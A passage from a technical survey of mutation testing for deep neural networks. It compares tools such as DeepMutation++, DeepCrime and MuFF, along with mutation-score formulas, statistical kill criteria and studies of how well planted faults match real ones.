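Some operators cannot produce a useful mutant of certain networks at any setting. When Kim and colleagues applied layer removal to a digit classifier, it changed no predictions because the only layers it could remove were dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards.

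DeepMutation++ filters out badly damaged mutants. As Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe, it discards any whose accuracy is below 90% of the original network's, then any that fail on more than 20% of the test inputs. Kim and colleagues warn that with a bad setting, filtering may leave no mutants, or only ones that no test can kill. In *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report that the original DeepMutation ran for days without producing a usable mutant when set to alter more than 5% of a network's neurons.

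DeepCrime searches for good settings instead. For the batch size, it tries a quarter, half, twice and four times the original value. For the learning rate and the number of epochs, it uses binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, to find faults that tests can detect, but not too easily. Every setting it tries requires another round of training.

### MuFF's inhibitors and stability check

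Kim and colleagues wanted this kind of control without the retraining. Their tool, MuFF, has two post-training operators that shrink weights:

w′ = w(1 − λ).

The weight inhibitor shrinks a random share of the network's weights, while the neuron inhibitor shrinks only the outgoing weights of a random share of neurons. The strength λ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which has much the same effect as blocking. The weights never grow or change sign.

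Weight noise in DeepMutation++ is less predictable. The tool multiplies each chosen weight by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number, so the weight changes sign when ε is below −1. It then clips the result to the range from −1 to 1, so a weight of 2 would become 1 even with no noise.

MuFF uses binary search to find a suitable λ. If a mutant is killed, the tool saves it and tries a smaller λ, and if the mutant survives, the tool tries a larger one. On the pet network, it would start by shrinking the first neuron's outgoing weight with λ = 0.5. The borderline cat's score drops from 10 to 5, below the dog score of 7, so the mutant is killed. At λ = 0.25 the score is 7.5 and the mutant survives. At 0.375 the score is 6.25 and the mutant is killed. The search converges on 0.3, where the two scores are equal. The clear cat's label changes only when λ exceeds 0.8.

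On real networks, the choice of weights or neurons is random, so the same setting can produce very different mutants. Kim and colleagues applied neuron inversion twice to one digit classifier and got two mutants whose accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. When they applied it once to each of two separately trained classifiers, the difference was 63 points.

MuFF therefore starts with 20 trained copies of the original network and mutates each one. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the mutants' accuracies, then the relative standard error:

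RSE = σ / (μ√n),

where n is the number of mutated networks. If this is below 5%, MuFF accepts the estimate as stable. Otherwise it mutates all 20 originals again and adds the results, up to a total of 100 networks. If the accuracies have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the RSE is 7.5% with 20 networks, 5.3% with 40 and 4.3% with 60, so MuFF stops at 60. If even 100 networks aren't enough, it tries a smaller λ.

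Kim and colleagues tested whether the resulting mutants could be used to distinguish a strong test set from a weak one. They removed the inputs on which the classifiers were least confident and measured how far the mutation score fell. With the neuron inhibitor, the score fell by 100% for both a digit classifier and a speaker-recognition network. With weight noise, it fell by 97% and 26% respectively, and with the other four DeepMutation++ operators that change weights or neurons, it fell by less than 3%. The researchers used the same binary search for those operators, which makes the comparison fairer. However, they set the weight inhibitor's share of weights to 5% after trying five values on networks from the same study, so its results may be somewhat inflated.

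### The cost of retraining

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared how long the two approaches take on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Generating mutants and running the same sets of images through them took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, over 150 times as long. The researchers used only this one network because the comparison took so much computing time.

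Kim and colleagues measured the average time to generate one mutant across four networks. DeepMutation++ took 23 seconds, MuFF took just under six minutes, and DeepCrime took 5.7 hours. For a network that steers a simulated car, DeepCrime needed about 11 hours per mutant. MuFF is slower than DeepMutation++ because it checks stability and searches for a good setting.

### Predicting what retraining would do

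*TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, November 2026) tries to reproduce the effects of DeepCrime's faults without retraining the network. The tool takes a trained network and a requested fault, such as a lower learning rate, and predicts how each weight would have differed if training had included that fault. It then adds the predicted changes to the existing weights to make the mutant.

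The tool learned to do this from 25,252 pairs of original and mutant networks, made by applying 11 DeepCrime operators to 71 small classifiers. Both networks in a pair started training from the same random weights, because otherwise their neurons might end up in a different order. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons of the pet network, along with their connections, would leave every prediction unchanged, but a comparison of weights would show a large change because each position would hold different weights.

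A graph neural network makes the predictions. It represents the classifier's neurons as nodes and its weights as edges, so it can handle classifiers of different sizes. It was trained to make mutants that behaved like the retrained ones on up to 512 sample inputs and to predict weight changes in the right direction. When asked to replace an activation function, the tool does so directly and predicts only the accompanying weight changes.

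Ahmed and colleagues held back nine classifiers for testing. The median cosine similarity between the predicted and real weight changes was 0.227, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A random guess would score close to 0 across so many weights, so the tool had learned something. But the predictions were still poor. The researchers also measured the relative error,

‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖,

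where Δ is the real change in the weights and Δ̂ is the predicted one. The median error was 1.03, slightly worse than the error of exactly 1 that comes from predicting no change at all.

The predicted and retrained mutants also behaved only partly alike. The researchers compared which test inputs each got wrong, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The median was 0.232, compared with 0.126 for random weight changes of the same size. TensorMutation beat the random changes on only five of the nine classifiers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

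The approach also requires someone to retrain thousands of mutants before the tool can learn from them. This work is worthwhile only if testers can reuse the tool on many networks. So far the tool has worked only with simple fully connected classifiers, the largest with about 670,000 connections.

### Testing mutants faster

Post-training mutants are quick to make, but a tester may have thousands of them to run on thousands of inputs. Several methods reduce this work. Below, score error means the relative difference between a method's mutation score and the score from running every mutant on every input.

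In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) test two methods, clustering neurons and clustering mutants. Neuron clustering groups neurons with similar weights and mutates each group together, so an average of five neurons per group produces one-fifth as many mutants. Averaged over group sizes from one to ten, it cut testing time by 70% but made mutation scores 27% too high. This is unsurprising, because mutating several neurons at once has a larger effect than mutating one.

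Mutant clustering mutates neurons one at a time, groups mutants with similar changes in similar places, tests one from each group, and applies its result to the rest. This saved 35% of the time with an average score error of 2%. The average makes the method look more accurate than it is, because scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low.

Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, group mutants by their behaviour. They run every mutant on a small sample of the test set, usually one input per category, and list its scores for each category. A Fourier transform rewrites each list as a combination of waves, and the sizes of the waves serve as the mutant's signature. They then group mutants with similar signatures and run one from each group on the full test set.

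This saved 28% of the time, with an average score error of 0.72%. Grouping mutants by their raw scores instead raised the error to about 17.5%. It is unclear why the transform helps so much, since the sizes of the waves contain less information than the raw scores. For example, two mutants that score (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) on the same three inputs have identical signatures. The test sets killed every mutant of the eight image classifiers in the study, so for those networks the tool only had to estimate how many categories each mutant got wrong.

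Mure, a tool by Ghanbari and colleagues, saves time without introducing error into the mutation score. If a mutant's first altered layer is the seventh of ten, its first six layers compute exactly what the original's do. Mure runs those six layers once, stores their output and reuses it for every mutant that shares them. For 100 such mutants, this takes 6 + 100 × 4 = 406 layer runs per input instead of 1,000, which saves 59% of the time if all layers take equally long.

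Mure saved 45% on average, ranging from under 20% for two recurrent networks to 76% for an image classifier. The saving shrinks as testers mutate more neurons, because the first altered layer tends to come earlier. The proof that the scores are identical covers only operators that don't add or remove layers, and rounding on graphics processors can still introduce small differences.

The next table also includes boundary sampling, an earlier method that runs all the mutants but only on inputs near the boundary between two categories. Its figures come from the tests by Ghanbari and Tavakkol.

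| Method | Time saved | Score error | Largest network (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron clustering | 70% | 27% (too high) | 480,000 |
| Mutant clustering | 35% | 2% | 480,000 |
| Fourier signatures | 28% | 0.7% | 7.9 million |
| Boundary sampling | 67% | 11% | 7.9 million |
| Exact reuse (Mure) | 45% | None | 5 million |

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. When Ghanbari and colleagues reran the Fourier method on seven networks, without graphics processors, it saved 64% of the time with an error of 3.3%. Boundary sampling saved 89% with an error of 5%.

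None of these methods reduces the computation needed for retraining. Mure usually can't help with retrained mutants, because retraining tends to change the weights in every layer, leaving nothing to reuse. The networks in these trials were tiny by current standards. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the language models in the earlier logic trial, has about 70 billion parameters, almost 9,000 times as many as the largest network in the table.

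## When a mutant counts as killed, and how the mutation score is computed

In the bus fare program, one changed result was enough to kill a mutant, and the mutation score was the share of mutants killed. Researchers have adapted this rule to networks in several ways, and the same test set can score almost 0 by one method and 1 by another.

### Three formulas and four digits

The standard formula carries over directly from ordinary software:

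MS_standard = (number of mutants killed) / |M|,

where |M| is the number of mutants. A test set kills a mutant if the original network labels at least one input correctly and the mutant labels it wrongly.

Ma and colleagues rejected this formula for networks because a large test set kills mutants too easily. Suppose a mutant mislabels 1% of the images that the original gets right. A random test set of 100 such images has a 63% chance of killing it, and a set of 1,000 is almost certain to. Nearly every large test set would then score close to 1.

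Their own formula for DeepMutation counts categories, or classes:

MS_class = Σ (classes killed in mutant m) / (|M| × |C|),

where the sum runs over all the mutants and |C| is the number of classes. A test set kills the class "7" in a mutant if it contains an image of a seven that the original labels correctly and the mutant doesn't. A full score requires the test set to expose every mutant in every class.

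Another formula starts from single inputs. The killing score K(t) of an input t is the share of mutants whose output on t differs from the original's. The test set's score is the average:

MS_average = (1/|T|) Σ K(t),

where |T| is the number of test inputs. Calculating K(t) doesn't require a label, because it only compares outputs.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use two mutants and a test set of four handwritten digits to show how the first two formulas differ. The original network labels all four digits correctly.

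| Image | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | K(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Another 3 | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |

Both mutants make at least one mistake, so the standard score is 2/2 = 1. The test set kills two classes in mutant 1 (3 and 5) and three in mutant 2 (3, 5 and 7), so with ten digits the class score is (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 0.25. The average killing score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75.

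The class score of 0.25 is close to the maximum of 0.3 for these images, which show only three of the ten digits. A test set with fewer images than classes can never reach 1.

Adding a very clear image of a 1 that both mutants label correctly leaves the standard and class scores the same but lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.6. A tester could therefore raise the average by deleting easy images, even though the smaller test set wouldn't detect more faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues say that nobody can tell in advance which formula best reflects a test set's ability to find faults.

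### Two trainings without a fault already disagree

All three formulas can mislead when each mutant is a single network, because training is random. Kim and colleagues trained one digit classifier 20 times and removed a dropout layer from each copy, which doesn't affect a trained network's predictions. On 0.99% of the training images (almost 600 of 60,000), some of the 20 networks were right and others wrong, even though none had an effective fault. Under the standard rule, one such image in the test set is enough to "kill" a network that has only been retrained.

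Post-training mutants avoid this problem if they all come from the same trained network, but most operators make random changes. Kim and colleagues made 20 mutants of one digit classifier and found that mutants made with weight noise disagreed on 0.28% of the images, while those made with neuron inversion disagreed on 99.97%. The average performance of most mutants was still unstable after 100 copies for a network that estimates where an eye is looking and for another that steers a car.

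One possible remedy is to count a mutant as killed only if accuracy drops by more than a fixed amount. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, found that with such thresholds, whether a mutant counted as killed often changed from one run to the next. When they falsified 5% of the labels in one category of an object classifier's training data, the mutant counted as killed in some runs and not in others at a threshold of 1%.

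High thresholds can also miss severe faults. Jahangirova and Tonella deleted every zero from a digit classifier's training data, and the resulting mutant still didn't reliably count as killed at a 10% threshold. Zeros make up about a tenth of the digits, so even a network that gets all of them wrong loses only about 10 percentage points of accuracy.

### The statistical criterion

Jahangirova and Tonella propose comparing groups of networks instead. The tester trains the original n times and makes n copies of the mutant, retraining each copy if the fault affects training. The tester then measures every network's accuracy on the test data. The mutant is killed if

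p < 0.05 and d ≥ 0.2.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fault had no effect. They calculate it with a generalised linear model, which for two groups works much like a t-test. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They also check that they have enough networks to detect a real difference reliably. For a network that predicts a number, such as a steering angle, they compare the outputs directly.

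*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) uses the same test with 20 trainings in each group and a stricter effect size threshold of d = 0.5. The stricter threshold makes little difference with so few networks. A t-test on two groups of n networks is significant only if d√(n/2) exceeds about 2, which for n = 20 means a d of at least 0.64. Any difference that passes the significance test thus also passes the effect size test. The threshold matters more with larger groups, since with 200 networks in each, a d of about 0.2 is significant but falls below 0.5.

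The difference in accuracy can still be tiny. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained DeepCrime's digit classifier 200 times and found that its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. With that standard deviation, a d of 0.64 is a difference of 0.04 points, or four extra mistakes in 10,000 images.

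A criterion based on accuracy can also miss changes in behaviour. If a fault makes a classifier mislabel 50 images it used to get right and correctly label 50 it used to get wrong, its accuracy doesn't change and the mutant survives.

### DeepCrime's score

Eight of DeepCrime's 24 operators have a strength that can vary over a range, such as the percentage of training data to delete. Most of the others offer a list of choices, such as different loss functions. For each operator, Humbatova and colleagues score a test set by the settings it kills, relative to those that the training data kill:

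MS = |K_test ∩ K_train| / |K_train|.

Here K_test contains the settings killed by the test set, and K_train contains those killed by the training set. The training data is the reference because a network should be most sensitive to changes on the examples it learned from.

Suppose the training set kills every mutant with more than 5% of the data deleted, and the test set kills only those with at least 25% deleted. The highest setting is 99%, so this operator's score is (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) = 0.79. The overall score is the average of all the operators' scores, so an operator with two settings counts as much as one with twenty.

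### Verdicts that flip

Tambon and colleagues suspected that 20 trainings were still too few. They trained 200 digit classifiers normally and 200 more at each of five settings of the operator that deletes training data. They drew 20 normal networks and 20 mutated ones at random, applied DeepCrime's test, and repeated this many times. As a check, they compared normal networks with other normal networks.

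| Training data deleted | Share of draws in which the test reported a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% for normal networks is about what would be expected at a 5% significance level. The middle rows are more worrying because two teams that each train their own networks with 9.29% of the data deleted have about a 50% chance of reaching opposite verdicts, even with the same code, data and test set.

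When Tambon and colleagues applied the test to the networks that DeepCrime's developers had published, it killed the mutant with 9.29% of the data deleted but not the one with 12.38% deleted. Such a reversal can distort the mutation score. For operators like this one, DeepCrime uses binary search to find the weakest fault that a test set kills, so a single verdict that is wrong by chance sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

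### What the Bayesian estimate adds

Tambon and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with an estimate of π, the probability that the test reports a kill for a random draw of networks. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N draws with k kills, the updated distribution is

π ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k).

With 85 kills in 100 draws, π has a mean of 0.84 and lies between about 0.77 and 0.91 with 95% probability. That range is too narrow, because all the draws reuse the same 200 networks. The researchers therefore resample the collection of networks 100 times, calculate a distribution for each resample, and average the distributions. For the mutant with 18.57% of the data deleted, this gave an estimate of 0.8 with an interval 0.4 wide, so the fault is probably detectable, but the evidence is weak.

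To get a mutation score, they have to turn these distributions back into verdicts. They calculate a similarity ratio,

R = H(P, Q₀) / H(P, Q₁),

where P is the averaged distribution, Q₀ is the distribution for a mutant that is never killed, and Q₁ is the one for a mutant that is always killed. H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A ratio above 1 means that P is closer to "always killed". The mutation score is the share of mutants whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, and the researchers suggest 1.15 as a cautious choice.

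The five settings in the table have ratios of 0.91, 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 and more than 2. DeepCrime's test killed three of these five mutants, a share of 0.6. With a ratio threshold of 1.15, only one counts as killed, and the share drops to 0.2.

Reporting the estimate of π with its interval would be more informative than reporting the ratio. The mutant with an estimated π of 0.8 has a ratio of only 1.05, which counts as weak evidence on Tambon and colleagues' scale. The Hellinger distance is close to 1 for any two distributions that barely overlap, so most mutants between the extremes get a ratio near 1. The researchers based the scale on their own results and concede that its middle levels may seem arbitrary.

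The method also requires training ten times as many networks. The errors became fairly small only with about 190 networks per mutant, although very weak and very strong faults needed fewer. Humbatova and colleagues trained 13,400 networks to test 670 settings on five small systems, or 20 per setting. With 200 per setting, they would have needed 134,000.

### The killing probability of an input

The statistical criterion applies to a whole test set, but testers also want to know which inputs expose a mutant. Humbatova and colleagues pair each trained original with a trained copy of the mutant and define the killing probability of an input x as

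p_K(x) = (number of pairs in which the original is right on x and the mutant is wrong) / n.

If this happens in 6 of 20 pairs for an image of a smudged 7, the image's killing probability is 0.3. This is a rough estimate, so they add a 90% Wilson interval, which here runs from 0.16 to 0.48. They treat two killing probabilities as different only if their intervals don't overlap.

A killing probability above 0 doesn't prove that the fault changed how networks classify the input. If half of all normally trained networks read the smudged 7 correctly, then in a quarter of all pairs of normal networks the first will be right and the second wrong. A tester could measure this baseline by pairing original networks with each other. Killing scores for single inputs can also be used to flag doubtful predictions.

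### Equivalent, trivial and redundant mutants

Removing equivalent, trivial or redundant mutants changes the score. Running tests cannot prove that a mutant is equivalent to the original network, so researchers label mutants "likely equivalent" instead. Jahangirova and Tonella apply that label to any mutant that survives their largest test set, and Humbatova and colleagues apply it to any that survives the training data.

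Three of the 20 operators that Jahangirova and Tonella examined never produced a mutant that their tests could kill. These operators shuffled the training data, duplicated some of it, or changed the network's biases. The researchers note that an earlier study had used shuffling as a metamorphic relation, assuming that it should make no difference. They suggest that testers could use all such harmless changes as metamorphic relations for the same systems.

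To find trivial mutants, Jahangirova and Tonella try weak test sets, such as a random 5% of the images or only the images that are easy for the original model. For one digit classifier, deleting 75% of the training images of zeros produced a killable mutant and deleting 90% produced a trivial one, so only a narrow range of deletion rates was useful.

Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial if its average killing probability over the training data is at least 0.9. They found no trivial mutants for three of their five systems, partly because this threshold is hard to reach. One of the three systems recognises which of five people is speaking. A mutant of this system that guessed at random would be wrong about 80% of the time, which is too low to count as trivial. Replacing the network's loss function produced mutants with an average killing probability of 0.794, so many of them may have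 been little better than guessing.

A mutant is redundant if every test set that kills a particular other mutant also kills it. In the digit example, every image that exposes mutant 1 also exposes mutant 2, so mutant 2 is redundant. For retrained networks, Humbatova and colleagues check whether one mutant's killing probabilities are lower than another's on the inputs where the two clearly differ. By this measure, 38 of the 75 killable mutants of their digit classifier were redundant.

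For the steering network, 37 of 40 mutants were redundant, almost entirely because one mutant was very hard to kill. Without that mutant, only seven were redundant. A score based on this network's non-redundant mutants would therefore depend heavily on a single training experiment.

Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, rank mutants on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into types:

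Q = (1 − S)(1 − G).

S is the mutant's average killing probability over the test set. G measures how easily the inputs that kill it also kill mutants in general. A mutant with S = 0.02 and G = 0.10 scores 0.88, while one with S = 0.95 and G = 0.60 scores 0.02. A mutant that no input kills scores 0. Combining this measure with one for realism made it possible to drop up to 55.6% of the mutants while keeping typical levels of both.

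### How filtering moves the score

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, of which 20 are equivalent and 30 are trivial. A test set kills all the trivial ones and 25 of the 50 that are neither.

| Mutants removed | Killed | Remaining | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 100 | 0.55 |
| Equivalent | 55 | 80 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 25 | 70 | 0.36 |
| Both | 25 | 50 | 0.50 |

Removing equivalent mutants raises the mutation score. Removing trivial mutants lowers it, and so usually does removing redundant mutants, because redundant mutants tend to be easier to kill. *muPRL* (2024), which applies mutation testing to networks trained by reinforcement learning, excludes trivial mutants because they would inflate the score.

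DeepCrime's formula removes likely equivalent mutants automatically. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the tester adds noise to part of the training data. The training set kills every mutant with noise in at least 30% of the data, and the test set kills those with at least 50%. The test set kills the mutants in half of the full range of settings, but its score is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 because the formula ignores settings below 30%.

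Some filters depend on the test set. DeepMutation++ discards mutants that fail on more than 20% of the test inputs, so it may score two test sets on different mutants. In the four-digit example, it would discard both mutants, leaving none for computing a score.

### Comparing published scores

Humbatova and colleagues scored the same test sets with two tools:

| Network | DeepMutation++ | DeepCrime |
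|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Speaker recognition | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Steering | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Eye direction | 0.33 | 0.93 |

Both columns use the same digit images. The DeepMutation++ score is an average over single inputs, so it can be high only if most images expose most mutants. The DeepCrime score is calculated by taking the settings that the training data kills and finding the share that the whole test set also kills. The tools also insert different faults. Before calculating the DeepCrime score for the digit classifier, the researchers left out eight operators because there was too little data to decide reliably whether the mutants were killed.

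A reader comparing two published scores therefore needs to know which formula each study used, which operators and settings produced the mutants, and which mutants the researchers removed. If the scores rely on repeated training, the reader also needs to know how many networks were trained and what rule decided whether a mutant was killed.

The size of the test set also affects the score, even with the statistical criterion. For one of Jahangirova and Tonella's digit classifiers, a random sample of 700 test images scored 54%, and a sample of 7,000 scored 76%. Comparisons are fairest when the test sets are the same size and run on the same trained mutants. Even then, a small difference may depend on which networks the researchers happened to train, so they should repeat the calculation with newly trained networks before calling one test set better.

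## Whether mutants behave like real faults

Planted faults are a good guide to a test set's quality only if the inputs that expose them also tend to expose developers' real mistakes. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) cites several rigorous studies that confirm this coupling effect in ordinary software. The evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis, that programmers write nearly correct code, is inconclusive. Panichella and Liem doubt that either assumption carries over to networks.

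### Program, programmer and tests

In Panichella and Liem's analogy, the training data are the tests that the network must pass. In a second round of testing, a developer checks the trained network on held-out data and replaces it if it makes too many mistakes. They write both rounds as short test programs that each pass if accuracy is at least 90%.

It is also possible to assign the roles differently:

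| Role | Panichella and Liem | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The trained network | The training code and training data |
| Programmer | The training algorithm | The developer |
| Tests | The training data, then the held-out data | The held-out data |

Pre-training mutation fits better with the view that the developer's code and data are the source, which training turns into a network roughly as a compiler turns source code into a runnable program. A false training label is then a bug in the source. The held-out data, whose quality the mutation score is supposed to measure, stay the same. Panichella and Liem partly allow for this view, since they say the developer's code could count as either the program or a specification for it.

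Changing the roles doesn't answer their other objections. It isn't clear what counts as a small mutant. One step of training can change many weights, while slight noise in the training images may have no effect until many of the images contain it. Some data mistakes aren't small. Collecting examples in a biased way can lead to discriminatory decisions, even though no single example shows the bias.

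Panichella and Liem also point out that programmers usually improve their existing code, whereas machine learning teams often replace a whole model. They compare this to independent teams rewriting a project from scratch. They suggest that if a network will never evolve, it may make more sense to test it without looking inside.

Real faults give some support to doubts about the competent programmer hypothesis. In the study of 86 faults described below, 36 combine two or more mistakes, whereas DeepCrime plants only one at a time. One program had two wrong activation functions, the wrong loss function, the wrong optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights), and a badly chosen batch size and number of epochs.

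Mutation testing can work without the competent programmer hypothesis. In their TensorMutation paper, Ahmed and colleagues mention their earlier finding that even chains of mutations fail to reproduce most real faults in ordinary programs. Mutants of ordinary programs are still coupled to real bugs, and researchers can measure whether the same is true of networks.

### Finding real faults

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) was the first to compare how closely pre-training and post-training mutants resemble real faults. The comparison required faulty programs that still run, along with corrected versions, and these are rare. The paper cites an earlier study whose researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the faults they examined from GitHub and Stack Overflow.

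Curated collections are only somewhat better. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined how real the published faults are. Ahmed and colleagues report in the 86-fault study that this team could reproduce 52% of the faults, but put the figure at 54% in the TensorMutation paper.

Ahmed and colleagues used four of the seven fault collections they considered, and kept 86 of the 221 faults in those four. CleanML supplied 19 faults in training data, such as duplicates and missing values. The other 67 were faults in training programs: 25 from DeepFD, 18 from DeepLocalize and 24 from defect4ML. The researchers left out programs that crashed, had no test data or did something other than classification. Their results therefore apply to faults that make a classifier worse without stopping it from running.

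Two features of the sample weaken the evidence. CleanML has no official corrected datasets, so the researchers tried several cleaning methods for each fault and treated the version that gave the best performance as correct. The collections also seem to overlap. For example, DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML each include a 16-layer network trained on 979 examples. The 86 faults are therefore not fully independent, so the statistical tests below probably overstate the evidence.

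### Coupling strength and overlap

For each fault, Ahmed and colleagues compared the corrected program with the faulty one and with mutants of the corrected one, using five trained networks of each kind. For every test input t, they calculated the mutant's killing probability, p_M(t), which is the share of the five pairs of corrected and mutant networks in which the corrected network classifies t correctly and the mutant does not. They calculated the real fault's killing probability, p_F(t), in the same way, using the faulty networks instead of the mutants.

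Coupling strength measures how far the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault:

CS = Σ min(p_M(t), p_F(t)) / Σ p_M(t).

Overlap measures how similar the two patterns are as a whole:

IoU = Σ min(p_M(t), p_F(t)) / Σ max(p_M(t), p_F(t)).

Both sums run over the test set, and both measures range from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example with four images:

| Image | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
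|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The coupling strength is 1.0/1.2 = 0.83, and the overlap is 1.0/2.6 = 0.38. The mutant mostly fails where the real fault does, but the real fault also causes many failures that the mutant doesn't reproduce.

A high coupling strength is easy to reach when the mutant is very mild or the real fault is very severe. A mutant that fails on a single image has a coupling strength of 1 if the real fault always fails on that image too, and a real fault that ruins every prediction gives any mutant a coupling strength of 1. Overlap is low in both cases, because a high overlap also requires the mutant and the fault to do similar amounts of damage.

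### Results for 86 faults

The researchers made pre-training mutants with DeepCrime, which produced a median of 153 per fault, and post-training mutants with DeepMutation++. Running DeepMutation++ five times on each network with its default settings gave a median of 30 mutants per fault. Using it to alter between 1% and 100% of the weights or neurons gave a median of 16.

They then calculated the median coupling and median overlap for each of the three groups of mutants. The table shows how often the pre-training mutants had the highest median.

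| Collection | Faults | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

These counts include ties, which Ahmed and colleagues awarded to the pre-training mutants. Their reason was that pre-training mutation more often produced a few extremely realistic mutants, but that doesn't show which group has the higher median. Their descriptions of individual faults indicate that at least four of the wins on each measure were ties at zero. Removing those four would leave 52 and 60 wins, still a majority. The counting also put pre-training mutants at a disadvantage, because they had to beat both post-training groups to win.

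The significance tests do not depend on this tie-breaking rule. They compare the medians fault by fault, and all four comparisons between pre-training and post-training mutants gave p-values below 0.001. The effect size is the rank-biserial correlation, which ranks the differences by size and measures how strongly the ranks favour one side. It is 0 if the two sides balance and 1 if every difference favours the pre-training mutants.

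| Pre-training mutants compared with | Coupling | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation++, default settings | 0.758 | 0.845 |
| DeepMutation++, varied settings | 0.467 | 0.623 |

By the usual convention, values of 0.5 or more are large, so three of the four effects are large and the other is medium.

Seven faults had coupling and overlap near zero, usually because the models were too accurate or the data too simple to reveal any difference. One of these faulty programs came from defect4ML. In their later work on TensorMutation, Ahmed and colleagues found that the program's 200 test inputs contained only two distinct ones, too few for any informative comparison of mutants.

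Each program was also trained only five times, and verdicts on DeepCrime's mutants often flipped even with 20 trainings. A killing probability based on five pairs can take only six values. The medians over many mutants and faults should vary less than the figures for any one mutant.

### Which operators came closest

Ahmed and colleagues ranked 18 of DeepCrime's 24 operators and all eight DeepMutation++ operators for feed-forward networks. They left out the other six DeepCrime operators because these applied to too few of the programs or to none.

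Removing the validation data, changing the batch size and removing biases had the highest coupling, at about 0.60. Most pre-training operators exceeded 0.50. The best post-training operator, neuron blocking, reached about 0.50, and the operators that remove, add or duplicate layers had the lowest coupling.

It is odd that validation removal ranks first, because in the TensorMutation study it left the trained weights unchanged in 13 of the 17 programs where it applied. DeepCrime normally discards mutants that behave like the original, so the ranking is probably based on the cases where the operator did have an effect. The operator may also have scored well on coupling strength because its mutants tend to be mild.

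Overlap was much lower. For pre-training operators, it ranged from about 0.15 for changing the initial weights to 0.25 for changing the dropout rate. Neuron inversion, the best post-training operator, scored 0.17 with default settings and 0.18 with varied ones. Both scores are higher than that of the weakest pre-training operator, although Ahmed and colleagues say the pre-training advantage holds for every operator. Pre-training mutants were more realistic overall, but even the best operators of either kind had little overlap with real faults.

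Both measures were lower for the data faults in CleanML than for faults in training programs. Overlap stayed below 0.4 for every data fault, whereas it came close to 1 for some mutants of the other programs. DeepCrime can delete or mislabel training examples, but it has no operator for faults such as inconsistent spellings of the same restaurant's name. Post-training operators are even less related to such faults.

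Ahmed and colleagues recommend prioritizing pre-training mutants. A team that can make only a few could use the highest-ranked operators for those and add post-training mutants that alter weights or neurons.

### Choosing mutants that are both realistic and hard to kill

A realistic mutant may be so easy to kill that it adds nothing to a test. In April 2026, Ahmed and Makedonski, with two colleagues, looked for DeepCrime settings that produce mutants that are both realistic and hard to kill. They measured realism by overlap with the real fault, and difficulty of killing by the quality score Q described earlier, which is high for mutants that few inputs kill. The two measures were nearly independent. Mutants were spread over all four combinations of high and low, in roughly equal shares for DeepFD and DeepLocalize.

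The researchers grouped similar settings into 123 families, such as deleting 5–15% of the training data. A family passed if at least a quarter of its mutants were at or above the median on both measures. Using CleanML, DeepFD and DeepLocalize, they kept 51 families, then tested them on the faults in defect4ML.

This gave the 55.6% reduction mentioned earlier, from 4,939 mutants to 2,194. The share of mutants that were high on both measures rose modestly, from 22.1% to 26.6%. These percentages imply that about 580 of the roughly 1,090 such mutants remained, while deleting the same number of mutants at random would have left about 485. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having fewer mutants to run, which random deletion would also achieve.

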